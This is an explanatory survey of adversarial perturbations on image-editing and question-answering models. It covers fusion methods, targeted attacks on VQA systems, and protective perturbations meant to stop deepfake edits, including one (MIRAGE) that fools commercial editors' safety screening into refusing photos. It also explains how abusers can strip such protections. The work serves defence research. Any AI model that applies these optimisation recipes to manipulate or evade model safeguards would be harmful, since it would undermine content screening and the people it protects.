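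A different kind of editor shows why appending the text may not be enough. In *Learning to Globally Edit Images with Textual Description*, Wang, Williams and Kang (2018) trained GANs to change the whole picture, such as its brightness. They used about 2,000 pairs of photos from before and after retouching, with descriptions by online workers. They found the version that appended text features to image features hard to get working, partly because the same system had to both brighten and darken. Another version passed the image features through five learned filters, decoded five pictures, and mixed them using weights set by the text, so numbers from the text multiplied numbers from the image.

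### Joining, scaling or multiplying

Three fusion methods are easiest to compare on a single output number o. With f for the image features and c for the text features, they are:

- concatenation: o = a · f + b · c
- FiLM: o = (u · c)(a · f) + b · c
- bilinear fusion: o = fᵀ W c

The network learns the lists a, b and u and the matrix W. Placing the two lists side by side and applying a learned layer gives the first formula. In that formula, the text adds the same amount whatever the photo shows.

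Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) also lets the text scale the image's contribution. *FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for answering questions about pictures of simple shapes. Their system answered 97.7% correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 76.6% for a system that used attention. In their version, any function of the text can take the place of u · c. A scale of 3 amplifies a feature, −1 reverses it and 0 switches it off. Concatenation is the special case where the scale is always 1.

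FiLM scales each feature by the same amount across the whole image, but it can still single out an object. If a question about a red cube amplifies the features for "red" and "cube", the regions with those features stand out. This suggests that an attacker could draw the system to another region by adding the amplified features there.

Bilinear fusion multiplies every image feature by every text feature and adds up the products, each with its own weight. *Gated networks* (2015) explains the name: with either input held fixed, the output is linear in the other. Take

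W = [[1, −1], [0, 1]]

and f = (2, 1). For the text c = (1, 0), the output is 2. For c = (0, 1), it is −2 + 1 = −1.

Such a matrix for every output takes a lot of memory. With 512 image features, 128 text features and 512 outputs, the layer would need 33.6 million weights. Mao and colleagues use a low-rank version:

o = P(Uᵀf ⊙ Vᵀc)

Here o is the whole list of outputs. U and V reduce the image and text features to d numbers each, the layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and P combines the d products into the outputs. At d = 256, this takes about 295,000 weights. The layer adds the result to the original image features, and the editor uses four such layers in a row.

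The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Each of the d products contributes a matrix of rank 1, so the matrix for a single output has a rank of at most d. Mao and colleagues tried d = 2, 64 and 256, but 256 can't be a true rank, because a 512 × 128 matrix has a rank of at most 128. They also say that d should not exceed the smaller dimension. The extra products may still help, because all the outputs share them and each output can mix them differently.

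### Is FiLM a bilinear map of rank 2?

Mao and colleagues offer a proof that FiLM is a bilinear map with a matrix of rank at most 2, and conclude that bilinear fusion can represent more than FiLM. The proof treats FiLM's two terms separately.

The first term, (u · c)(a · f), equals fᵀ(a uᵀ)c. The matrix a uᵀ has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of u.

The second term, b · c, doesn't contain f. To write it in the form fᵀ W′ c, Mao and colleagues need a matrix with fᵀ W′ = bᵀ. They choose a nonzero image feature f_k, set row k to bᵀ divided by f_k, and fill the other rows with zeros, so multiplying by fᵀ cancels the division. This matrix also has rank 1, so the sum of the two matrices has rank at most 2.

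W′ can't be the weights of a trained layer, because it contains f_k, a value from the photo, and a trained layer uses the same weights for all photos. Suppose b = (4, 6). The first row of W′ has to be (2, 3) for a photo with f = (2, 1), but (1, 1.5) for one with f = (4, 1). More simply, FiLM as written isn't bilinear because doubling f doubles the output of any bilinear map but leaves FiLM's second term unchanged.

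A small change repairs the proof: appending a constant 1 to the image features and using the matrix a uᵀ with b as an extra bottom row. The 1 multiplies b, so the matrix no longer depends on the photo, and its rank is still at most 2. Appending a constant 1 to the text features as well makes concatenation a bilinear map of rank at most 2.

Mao and colleagues' formula for their layer includes no such constant. Their code may still include one, because they compute Uᵀf and Vᵀc with convolutions, which usually add a learned constant to each output. If theirs do, the layer can represent a term that depends only on the text. Otherwise, the proof doesn't establish that the layer can do everything FiLM can.

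### What the Inception Scores measure

Mao and colleagues compared the methods by Inception Score, which uses a classifier to judge generated pictures:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))])

Here p(y | x) is the classifier's distribution over labels for one picture, and p(y) is the average of these distributions over all pictures. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the labels vary. With two classes, an editor scores 2 if the classifier is certain about every picture and assigns half of the pictures to each class. It scores 1 if every picture gets the same label, or if the classifier is undecided about all of them.

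For each test class, they chose one photo and one description at random, then applied every description to every photo. With 40 bird classes, that makes 1,600 edited pictures. The results, with the paper's error ranges, were:

| Fusion | Birds | Flowers | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 1.92 ± 0.05 | 5.03 ± 0.62 | 8.65 ± 1.33 |
| FiLM | 2.59 ± 0.11 | 4.83 ± 0.48 | 8.78 ± 1.43 |
| Bilinear, d = 2 | 2.60 ± 0.11 | 4.93 ± 0.39 | 9.30 ± 1.48 |
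| Bilinear, d = 64 | 2.63 ± 0.17 | 5.40 ± 0.62 | 10.94 ± 2.28 |
| Bilinear, d = 256 | 2.76 ± 0.08 | 6.26 ± 0.44 | 11.63 ± 2.15 |

The average score rises with d on all three datasets, which is some evidence that the extra products help. But the ranges for FiLM and the largest bilinear layer overlap on birds and fashion, and are clearly separate only on flowers. The paper doesn't explain how the ranges were calculated.

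In the d = 2 row, the bilinear layer matches FiLM's score, which is odd. The theory seems to predict this, but it only concerns one output at a time. With many outputs, the bilinear layer should be much weaker, because it has to build them all from the same two products, while FiLM gives each output its own scale. The matching scores suggest either that these edits need little fusion or that the score is barely sensitive to the difference.

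The score also doesn't measure whether the edited picture matches the text or keeps the pose and background. An editor that ignored every instruction and returned the source photos would probably score much higher than the real editors. Its outputs would be real photos spread evenly over 40 bird classes, and Mao and colleagues had fine-tuned the classifier on the test images. If the classifier recognised them all with confidence, the score would be close to 40, compared with 2.76 for the best editor. The paper's example pictures are better evidence of edit quality. In them, the bilinear editor puts colours in the right places more often than the concatenation editor, which sometimes produces the same meaningless picture for photos with complex backgrounds. However, the paper shows only a few examples and reports no human ratings.

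### How the instruction could change an attack

None of these papers on fusion tested attacks. What follows is a derivation from the three formulas, not an experimental result.

An output's sensitivity to the image features is its gradient with respect to f. For a single output, the gradients are:

| Fusion | Sensitivity to f | Effect of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | a | None |
| FiLM | (u · c) a | Rescales, reverses or cancels it |
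| Bilinear | W c | Can change its direction |

Under concatenation, a small change in the image features has the same effect on the output for every instruction, so an attacker who finds the best direction for that change can reuse it for all instructions.

Under FiLM, the sensitivity always lies on the line along a. The text can make the effect of a perturbation three times as strong, reverse it or cancel it. Reversal matters in a targeted attack because it pushes the output away from the target, but it matters less if the attacker only wants to spoil the edit.

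With bilinear fusion, a change to the image features can have a strong effect under one instruction and none under another. For example, with the same matrix as before, W = [[1, −1], [0, 1]], suppose a perturbation changes the image features by (0, 0.1). For c = (1, 0), the sensitivity W c is (1, 0), so the output doesn't change. For c = (0, 1), the sensitivity is (−1, 1), so the output rises by 0.1.

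An attacker who can't predict the instruction can still choose a compromise, so bilinear fusion isn't a defence. For example, changing the image features by (−0.07, 0.07), which has almost the same L2 norm, moves the output by −0.07 for the first instruction and by 0.14 for the second. An attacker could find such compromises by averaging the loss over many likely instructions, much as attackers average over randomised defences.

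The differences between the three methods also shrink in a complete editor, which has many outputs and several layers. Under concatenation, the text can still push a feature below zero, where a common type of layer sets it to zero and blocks its gradient. The gap between FiLM and bilinear fusion is smaller still. If the next layer takes a weighted sum of FiLM's outputs, the part that depends on the image is

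Σᵢ pᵢ (uᵢ · c)(aᵢ · f)

which is the formula for one output of Mao and colleagues' low-rank layer. Each term has a fixed direction, but the text sets the size of each, so the direction of the sum depends on the text. Two FiLM outputs with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are enough to produce any direction in the plane.

The attacker also changes pixels rather than features, and the image encoder in these editors does not take the instruction as input. A perturbation that made the encoder produce another photo's features would therefore work under every instruction, whichever fusion method the editor used. The derivation matters most for attacks that optimise the edited picture and least for those that target the encoder.

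To test the derivation, someone could train Mao and colleagues' editor with each of the three fusion methods on the same fixed VGG encoder, make perturbations using one description, and measure how much of their effect remains with another. If the derivation holds for whole editors, perturbations should lose the least effect under concatenation.

### The closest experiment: answering questions about images

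Xu and colleagues, whose paper also contains the DenseCap experiment, in 2017 attacked MCB, a system that uses bilinear fusion to answer questions about images rather than edit them. Its method, compact bilinear pooling, approximates the products of all pairs of image and text features in a shorter list. For comparison, they also attacked N2NMN, which assembles a different network from ready-made modules for each question.

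A target consisted of a question and a wrong answer, and the attack could change only the image. Its loss was

L(target) + 1[prediction ≠ target] · (τ − L(prediction)) + 10 · max(0, distance − B + 2)

where L is the negative log probability of an answer. The first term makes the target more likely. The second makes the current answer less likely as long as it is wrong for the attacker's purposes, and the constant τ keeps this term from going negative. The third is zero until the perturbation comes close to the limit B, so the attack doesn't spend effort on shrinking a perturbation that is already small enough. *Show-and-Fool*, by contrast, penalises every change.

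The limit was generous, allowing a typical change of 20 levels out of 255. The average perturbation stayed below 10 levels, still much larger than the roughly half a level in *Show-and-Fool*.

The attack worked on about 95% of 30,000 combinations of five photos and 6,000 question-answer pairs. Depending on the photo, the success rate ranged from 94.7% to 95.2% on MCB and from 94.3% to 96.2% on N2NMN. The attack also succeeded against both systems on all 100 hand-picked combinations with plausible wrong answers. Bilinear fusion didn't prevent targeted attacks when the attacker knew the model and the question.

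Both systems also use attention, and the perturbations shifted it to the wrong parts of the image. In one example, they focused on a stop sign before the attack, but afterward they focused on a street sign and answered that it was a one-way sign. In another, attention moved from rail tracks to windows that looked like those of a bus. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often attention moved.

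The choice of photo hardly mattered. In a test with ten question-answer pairs and 5,000 photos, nine pairs worked on every photo and one worked on none, for both MCB and N2NMN. The pair that failed on MCB was "playing wii" as the answer to why a girl was standing in a room with an object in each hand. The pair that failed on N2NMN was "japan" as the maker of a plane.

This led Xu and colleagues to try answers that didn't fit the question, such as a colour for a question that began with "how many". The success rate fell to 7.8% on MCB and 4.6% on N2NMN. In one failed attempt, the target answer to "What animal is next to the man?" was "partly". After the attack, MCB's top answer was "yes", with a probability of only 4.2%, and "partly" was not in the top five.

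They attribute this to a language prior, meaning that the question alone makes some answers very unlikely. The derivation above suggests how that could work in a bilinear system. If the score of answer i is roughly fᵀ Wᵢ c, and Wᵢ c is close to zero when the question is "how many" and the answer is "silver", then hardly any change to the image can raise that score. But the prior can't be specific to bilinear fusion, because N2NMN resisted unsuitable answers even better.

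The prior gives users limited protection, because an attacker who wants to mislead someone will usually choose a believable answer, and those were the easy targets. Similarly, an image-editing model might resist a perturbation meant to cause an edit unrelated to the instruction, but still be easy to push towards a related edit that is wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because choosing an answer from a fixed list is very different from generating a picture.

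It also does not show whether a perturbation made for one question works for another. Xu and colleagues did test transfer between the two systems, MCB and N2NMN. Of 100 perturbations made for MCB, 79 also produced the target answer on N2NMN, and 60 of 100 worked in the other direction. These rates are very high for targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues attribute them to the image features both systems take from the same pretrained network. In this case, sharing an encoder seems to have mattered more than the differences in how the systems combined image and text.

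### Attacks on GAN-based editors

No one appears to have published an attack on the image editors built by Dong and colleagues or Mao and colleagues. Researchers have attacked other GAN-based editors, mainly to protect photos of faces, and some of those experiments varied the instruction.

GANimation takes its instructions as numbers for facial movements, such as raising an eyebrow, rather than as text. Ruiz and colleagues made perturbations for one movement and tested them on others. They counted an output as spoiled if its distance from the normal output reached 0.05:

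| Perturbation made for | Outputs spoiled | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong movement | 45.7% | 0.053 |
| The right movement | 68.7% | 0.071 |
| All movements, averaged at every step | 53.8% | 0.062 |
| All movements in turn, one per step | 75.6% | 0.075 |

Knowing the instruction helped, as expected in a system where instruction and image interact. GANimation produces new colours and a mask that determines where to apply them, so a perturbation that spoils the colours around the mouth has no visible effect when the mask covers only the eyes. But the average distances are all close to the threshold for success, so the percentages make the differences look larger than they are. Surprisingly, cycling through all the movements worked better than using the right one. The attack aimed at the right movement had strictly more useful information, so cycling most likely just happened to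 be a better way to search.

Ruiz and colleagues also tried to make GANimation return the photo unedited. Without a perturbation, the average distance between input and output was 0.0215. A perturbation made for the wrong movement reduced it to 0.0003. Perturbations that block an edit therefore carried over between instructions much better than those that spoil one. The mask may explain this too, because a perturbation that closes the mask everywhere would block any movement.

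*StyleCLIP* (2021) takes free text and combines CLIP with StyleGAN, a GAN that generates realistic pictures from a list of numbers called the latent code. StyleCLIP finds a code for the photo, changes the code to fit the text, and generates a new picture. One of its methods turns each text into a direction for changing the code and uses the same direction for every photo.

Because a user can type anything, someone protecting a photo can't prepare for every instruction. Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, compared two ways around this. The output attack pushes the edited picture away from its normal version for five known instructions. The encoder attack ignores the instructions and pushes the latent code away from its normal value:

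maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05

where E is the encoder, and the norm stands for whatever distance suits the code. They tested 500 photos of faces, with perturbations designed to work on StyleCLIP and three other systems at once. On StyleCLIP, the output attack succeeded 98.8% of the time with the known instructions and 94.8% with five others. The encoder attack reached 98.8% and 98.4%, and it was about 46 times faster to compute.

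This is the most direct evidence on how well perturbations carry over between text instructions, and the loss is small. The small loss fits the derivation, since adding a direction to a latent code resembles concatenation, where the text doesn't alter the sensitivity. However, the success criterion was lenient, because a disruption passed if it exceeded a threshold on any one of three measures: pixel difference, perceptual difference or apparent change of identity. Shim and Yoon themselves show an output attack that produces a large pixel difference but mostly changes the background, leaving the edited face usable.

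The encoder attack isn't always better, either. On a diffusion-based face editor in the same study, it succeeded 63.2% of the time with new instructions, compared with 88.6% for the output attack. Only 56.2% of the photos disrupted all four systems under the encoder attack, and only 50.2% did under the output attack.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *UnGANable*, attack the step in which such editors find a latent code for the photo. This can involve hundreds of rounds of optimisation:

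z\* = argmin over z of L(x, G(z))

Sending gradients back through all those rounds is impractical, so when the defender has access to the GAN, Li and colleagues train a separate encoder to predict the code in one step. They use this encoder to find a perturbation that moves the code far from the correct one. A defender without access to the GAN can only push the photo's features on a public network away from their normal values. Li and colleagues found that the person editing the photo can weaken the protection slightly by smoothing the photo or running the search for longer. Like Shim and Yoon, they reason that the protection has to act before the editor has the correct code, because after that its user can make any change.

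*TAFIM* (2021) trains networks to combine perturbations for several face-editing models into a single perturbation, with a plain coloured picture as each model's target output. More recent work of this kind, such as *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), is about diffusion editors.

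## Can an invisible change to a photo prevent it from being edited?

A stranger who has someone's photo can type a request and get a convincing picture of that person undressed, or in a place they have never been. The best-known case involves Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites several reports about it. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published research titled "Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children". In June, Reuters reported that Canada's privacy watchdog had found that Grok's image tool violated privacy law, and the Guardian reported that new claimants were seeking to sue xAI after a test case by a Labour MP. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC News report from April that Grok was still making sexual deepfakes.

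A protective perturbation can prevent a photo from being edited under favourable conditions. In the best result so far, a change of at most 12 levels out of 255 cut an open editor's success rate on full-body photos from 82% to 5%. But the protectors had access to that editor's parameters, and nobody compressed or cleaned the photos before editing them. Protection is usually much weaker without those advantages. The only approach that has worked well on closed commercial editors makes them refuse the photo.

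### What happens to a photo inside a diffusion editor

A diffusion editor encodes the photo into a latent, removes noise in steps and decodes the result. In FLUX.1 Kontext, an open editor, the encoder shrinks a 512-by-512-pixel photo eightfold in each direction, and the editor groups the result into 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 by 16 pixels. Some editors start denoising from pure noise and others from a noisy version of the photo's latent. Older editors often take 50 or 100 steps, and some recent ones take only four. In each step, cross-attention connects the picture to the instruction.

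In cross-attention, each position i in the picture has a query qᵢ, and each word j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. All of these are lists of d numbers. The network computes

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

For the instruction "make the coat red", positions on the coat should give most of their weight to "coat" and "red". Captioners use the same soft attention, except that here picture positions attend to words.

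Newer editors such as FLUX.1 Kontext are diffusion transformers, which use joint attention. Each token of the new picture divides its attention among the instruction, the source photo and the rest of the new picture, in shares that add up to 1.

A protective perturbation can act in three places: on the encoder's latent, on the denoising process as a whole, or on attention.

### PhotoGuard

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced this kind of protection for diffusion editors. Their method, PhotoGuard, has a simple version that attacks the encoder:

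minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E is the encoder, x is the photo, and z_target is the latent of a plain grey picture. If the attack works, a person still sees the photo, but the editing model receives a latent close to that of the grey picture. The attack doesn't require the editing instruction or the denoising network.

The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent. With colour values from 0 to 255 and x′ for the current version of the protected photo, one step is

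x′ ← clip₀,₂₅₅( x + clip₋ε,ε( x′ − α · sign(g) − x ) )

where g is the gradient of the loss and α the step size. The inner clip keeps the total change within the limit, and the outer one keeps the colours valid. Salman and colleagues used a limit of 16 levels, steps of 2 levels and 200 steps. Suppose a value was 100 in the original photo and is now 115. If the gradient is negative, raising the value lowers the loss, so the step takes it to 117. That is 17 levels above the original, so the inner clip brings it back to 116.

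The encoder attack doesn't stop the editor from following the instruction. In one example, Salman and colleagues protected a photo of two men and asked for "two men in a wedding". The editor still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. Their stronger version therefore targets the finished picture:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the whole editor. In the same example, this removed the wedding suits too. But the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which took more memory than their 40-gigabyte graphics card had, so they used only a few steps. And because f includes an instruction, the photo's owner has to guess one.

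They tested both versions on 60 edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5, comparing each edit of a protected photo with the same edit of the clean one. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures, the encoder attack scored 0.58 and the stronger attack 0.50. Random noise of the same strength scored 0.75, although it didn't stop the editor at all. SSIM can therefore fall well below 1 even when an edit succeeds, so a different but equally convincing edit would look like successful protection.

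The test's choice of random seed also favored PhotoGuard. Salman and colleagues looked for a seed that gave a realistic edit of the clean photo, then used the same seed on the protected one. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but an abuser can try many seeds on the protected photo and keep the best result.

Many variants followed. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes EditShield, which shifts the photo's latent representation so that edits come out mismatched or unrealistic. DiffusionGuard targets the early denoising steps and is meant for when the owner doesn't know which part of the photo an abuser will edit.

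### Attacking attention

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, target cross-attention. Their method, HAAD-KV, protects against someone who fine-tunes a model on a few photos of a person and then generates new pictures of them. Each round has two updates:

W ← W − l ∇_W L

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ₓ L) )

L is the error in predicting the noise, and W holds the parameters that produce keys and values in the middle of the denoising network. The first update trains the model on the photos with learning rate l, as an abuser would. The second changes the photos to increase the error, and Π keeps the change within the limit. HAAD-KV gave the best protection in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, an editor that just follows a typed request doesn't train on the photo, so this is weak evidence about protection against ordinary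 edits.

In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) attack the joint attention of diffusion transformers. Their perturbation lowers the share of attention from the new picture to the source photo. They report that it consistently blocked unwanted edits in tests on two editors, FLUX.1 Kontext and Step1X-Edit.

Abdel Magid and colleagues instead raise the photo's share of the editor's attention. They reason that an editor can still follow the instruction if it ignores the photo, but has no attention left for the instruction if it attends only to the photo. They checked this by setting the shares directly inside FLUX.1 Kontext. With the photo's share at zero, the editor still produced plausible pictures of what the instruction described. When the photo's share was 1 in enough of the early layers, the editor reproduced the photo, including when the photo was entirely black.

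Their method, Copying-as-Defense (CaD), looks for a perturbation that has the same effect:

minimise the average of (1 − m)²

where m is the share that one token of the new picture gives to the source photo, and the average runs over all those tokens in a few early layers. If a token gives 0.3 to the photo, its penalty is 0.49. At 0.9 the penalty is only 0.01, and the instruction and the rest of the picture have to divide the remaining 0.1 between them. Because the loss uses only early layers, the gradient has a short way back. Protecting one photo takes about 11 minutes with FLUX.1 Kontext, compared with 16 for DeContext.

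They tested four protections at 12 levels on 20 portraits and 30 full-body photos, with 15 edits of each. Diff-PGD, the baseline that attacks the denoising process, increases the network's prediction error. A vision-language model judged whether each edit succeeded, and the success rates were:

| Protection | Acts on | FLUX.1 Kontext, portraits | FLUX.1 Kontext, full-body | FIBO Edit, portraits | FIBO Edit, full-body |
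|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.0% | 81.6% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder | 78.0% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Diff-PGD | Denoising | 52.0% | 44.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% |
| DeContext | Attention, lowered | 21.0% | 24.9% | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| CaD | Attention, raised | 16.0% | 5.1% | 18.3% | 56.4% |

PhotoGuard's encoder attack had almost no effect, even though Abdel Magid and colleagues made new perturbations for each editor's own encoder. CaD performed best in three of the four columns, but it failed to stop more than half of FIBO Edit's edits to full-body photos.

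When a photo is protected by CaD, the editor returns a poor copy of it. A face recognition score comparing the output with the original would be close to 1 for an exact copy, but protected portraits scored only 0.33 and protected full-body photos 0.27. Ordinary edits by FLUX.1 Kontext scored 0.91 and 0.78 respectively. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe the result as often a "lossy copy". This may work in a victim's favour, since a picture in which nobody can recognise her does her less harm.

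DeContext also looks better than its critics suggest, for the same reason. On portraits, its face score also fell, to 0.35, while the outputs matched the requested description slightly better than those for unprotected photos. The editor did what the abuser asked but drew a different person. Abdel Magid and colleagues regard this as a failure to prevent the edit, but for the person in the photo, being kept out of the edited image is a large part of the purpose of protection.

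Their explanation of DeContext's weakness is also only partly convincing. They argue that lowering the average attention to the photo works poorly when the person fills little of it, because the perturbation can lower the average by reducing attention to the background alone. In one of their full-body photos, the face covers just 49 of the 1,024 tokens. Yet in FLUX.1 Kontext, DeContext allowed only slightly more edits on full-body photos (24.9%) than on portraits (21.0%). In another test, they lowered attention in the same early layers that CaD uses, and 80.7% of the edits succeeded. This shows that lowering attention in those layers doesn't work, but DeContext lowers it in later layers and prevents many more edits.

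### Does protection hold for any instruction?

A photo's owner can't know what editing instruction an abuser will type. An encoder attack doesn't depend on the instruction, but the damaged latent must still spoil whatever edit the abuser requests. As the derivation for bilinear fusion showed, an instruction can change how sensitive an editor is to a perturbation. On StyleCLIP, at least, Shim and Yoon's perturbations worked almost as well with new instructions as with known ones.

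For diffusion transformers, the evidence is encouraging but less direct. Abdel Magid and colleagues made the DeContext and Diff-PGD perturbations using a pool of 60 instructions, which included changes to expressions, accessories and scenes. They then tested full-body photos with requests for new clothes and scenes from a separate benchmark. Both methods blocked many of those edits in FLUX.1 Kontext, so their protection isn't limited to the exact wording of the pool. But many of the requests probably resembled instructions in the pool, and the overall success rates don't separate those requests from the rest.

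*AdLift* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) protects 3D scenes, which is harder because an abuser can view them from any angle. The scenes consist of Gaussians, soft coloured blobs in space that a program can combine into a picture from any viewpoint. If an owner protects each view separately, the perturbations conflict and partly cancel when the program fits a single scene to the views. AdLift instead perturbs the picture from one viewpoint with projected gradient descent, adjusts the blobs to reproduce that picture, then repeats both steps from another viewpoint.

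AdLift attacks parts of the editor that don't use the instruction, mainly the encoder. Huang and colleagues tested it on four scenes with InstructPix2Pix and two editors for 3D scenes. For InstructPix2Pix, they measured how closely the change in the picture matched the change the text asked for. This score averaged 0.188 without protection and 0.181 with AdLift's most disruptive version. On new viewpoints, it fell from 0.190 to 0.180. Both drops are small, and in the face scene random noise alone produced more than half of the effect.

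The edits did look different. Their similarity to edits of the original views fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the examples show unnatural faces. AdLift had its clearest success against the segmentation model that some 3D editors use to find the object they should change. Attacking that model lowered the instruction score from 0.134 to 0.039.

The protection isn't really invisible, though. The LPIPS between the rendered scene and the real photos, which measures the distance between their network features, rose from 0.08 to 0.31. Huang and colleagues describe their perturbation as strictly bounded, but the limit applies to the picture the blobs are supposed to reproduce. The blobs only approximate that picture, and the method sets no limit for viewpoints outside the training set.

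### Shrinking and compressing the photo

Phones take photos of 10 megapixels or more, and most editors shrink them first. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* that this shrinking weakens a protective perturbation. A perturbation made at full size is close to random noise from pixel to pixel. Shrinking the photo by a factor of s in each direction averages neighbouring pixels, so only about 1/s² of the perturbation's energy survives, or one sixteenth at s = 4.

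Making the perturbation on a smaller copy and enlarging it helps only near the size of that copy. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, the averaging method that attackers use against random defences. Here the owner averages the loss over many possible sizes. But a good average can hide a size at which protection fails, so Guo and colleagues aim for the weakest one:

max over δ, min over s: ‖E(Rₛ(x + δ)) − E(Rₛ x)‖ / ‖E(Rₛ x)‖

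where Rₛ shrinks the photo by the factor s. The perturbation pushes the latent away from its normal value instead of pulling it towards grey. Their method, SRIM, works on one size per step and picks each size with a probability proportional to exp(−r/τ), where r is its recent score and τ = 0.1. A size that scores 1.3 is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely to come up as one that scores 1.5.

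The test used 160 photos, protected at only 4 levels and shrunk by factors of up to 8. The table gives the LPIPS distance between edits of the protected and clean photos at the size where protection was weakest. A higher distance means more disruption. Mist is an older protection that pulls a photo's latent representation towards that of a patterned picture.

| Protection | FLUX.2-klein 4B | FLUX.2-dev | InstructPix2Pix |
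|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, averaged over sizes | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.163 |
| Mist, averaged over sizes | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| SRIM's loss, averaged over sizes | 0.382 | 0.319 | 0.250 |
| SRIM | 0.463 | 0.386 | 0.269 |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the loss, although Guo and colleagues present the focus on the weakest size as the main idea. On FLUX.2-klein, changing the loss adds 0.190 to Mist's score, and focusing on the weakest size adds another 0.081. Even this second gain seems to come from covering the range of sizes evenly. When the researchers set τ so high that SRIM picked sizes almost at random, the weakest score was 0.406, compared with 0.398 at the normal setting.

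The result also shows that an encoder attack can still disrupt new editors, despite PhotoGuard's poor results in the earlier table, if it uses a better loss than the distance to grey. However, Guo and colleagues measured how different the edits were, not whether they failed. They also tried only two instructions, turning the photo into a watercolour and making it snowy winter, which both change the whole picture. A request to alter someone's clothes might be easier or harder to block.

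SRIM's changes are also easier to see than those of the other methods at the same limit. When shrunk to one megapixel, photos protected with SRIM had an LPIPS distance of 0.207 from the originals, compared with 0.153 for Mist and 0.067 for PhotoGuard. Guo and colleagues therefore also compared the methods at equal visibility, and SRIM still disrupted edits about twice as much as the best older method.

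Compression remains a problem. In a test on 40 photos, JPEG compression reduced SRIM's score at the weakest size from 0.398 to 0.150. Noise and compression together reduced it to 0.077, about the same as Mist's 0.070. SRIM's training covers only resizing, but an owner could add compression to it. Another option is to put the perturbation where JPEG is less likely to discard it. According to the survey, DCT-Shield does this by changing the frequency coefficients that JPEG uses. *DCT-Shield* (2025) notes that raising the limit on ordinary perturbations also helps them survive compression but makes the photo visibly noisy.

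### Making a closed editor refuse

All of these methods need access to at least the editor's encoder, and companies keep theirs secret. Nasery and colleagues used PhotoGuard and newer methods to compute perturbations on FLUX.2-klein, then submitted the perturbed photos to GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. These commercial editors carried out most of the requested edits with high-quality results.

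Their own method, MIRAGE, leaves the image generator alone. Commercial editors screen each uploaded photo and refuse to edit it if it appears to break the rules. MIRAGE makes an innocent photo look like forbidden content to that screening:

maximise Σᵢ average over y of cos(Fᵢ(x + δ), Fᵢ(y)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The Fᵢ are open image and text encoders, and the y are a few examples of prohibited content. The companies' screening models are secret too, but recognising sexual content is much simpler than generating a picture, so a perturbation that fools eight different open models has a good chance of fooling a company's model as well.

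At 16 levels, MIRAGE made GPT-Image-2 refuse to edit nearly every photo, and the other two models refused about 90%. The refusal comes before any editing, so what the abuser types shouldn't matter. Compressing, blurring or halving the photo made no difference. Of the simple changes, cropping the photo as social media previews do weakened the protection most, but GPT-Image-2 still refused 72% of the cropped photos.

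A more skilled abuser can weaken the protection. When Nasery and colleagues used open models to counteract the perturbation, refusals by Gemini and Grok fell to 12.5%, although the process also altered the person's appearance. An abuser can also avoid the screening by editing the photo with an open model on their own computer.

MIRAGE has side effects that the refusal rate doesn't measure. The owner can't use these editors on the protected photo either. A social network that screens uploads in a similar way might flag an ordinary family photo as sexual content, with consequences for the person who posted it. The perturbation can leave visible marks at 16 levels; at 8 levels, Grok refused 75% of the full-body photos.

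### Can an abuser remove the protection?

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) is the best-known criticism of such protection. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which try to stop a model from learning an artist's style. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected works by ten artists and asked people to compare its pictures with those of a model trained on unprotected works. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer each kind half the time. When the researchers cleaned the protected images with the most effective simple method, people preferred the pictures from protected works more than 40% of the time for the typical artist. Even without cleaning, people preferred the pictures from Glaze-protected works 30% of the time, only because Hönig and colleagues used a different training script from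 Glaze's developers.

These percentages come from fine-tuning on 18 pictures, so they don't carry over to editing one photo. A later study, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), included protection against face editing. It used ordinary image generators to try to remove six kinds of protection in eight case studies. One was UnGANable, which is meant to stop GAN-based editors from finding the latent code of a face. The study kept only photos on which UnGANable had worked perfectly. After the best open model cleaned these photos, the editor recovered the person's identity in 78% of them. Simple smoothing gave 63%, although UnGANable's developers had found that it weakened the protection only slightly.

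The generators that people use to edit photos can also remove the protection, and newer and larger ones usually removed more of it than older ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 recovered 63% of the faces, compared with 76% for FLUX and 78% for Stable Diffusion 3.

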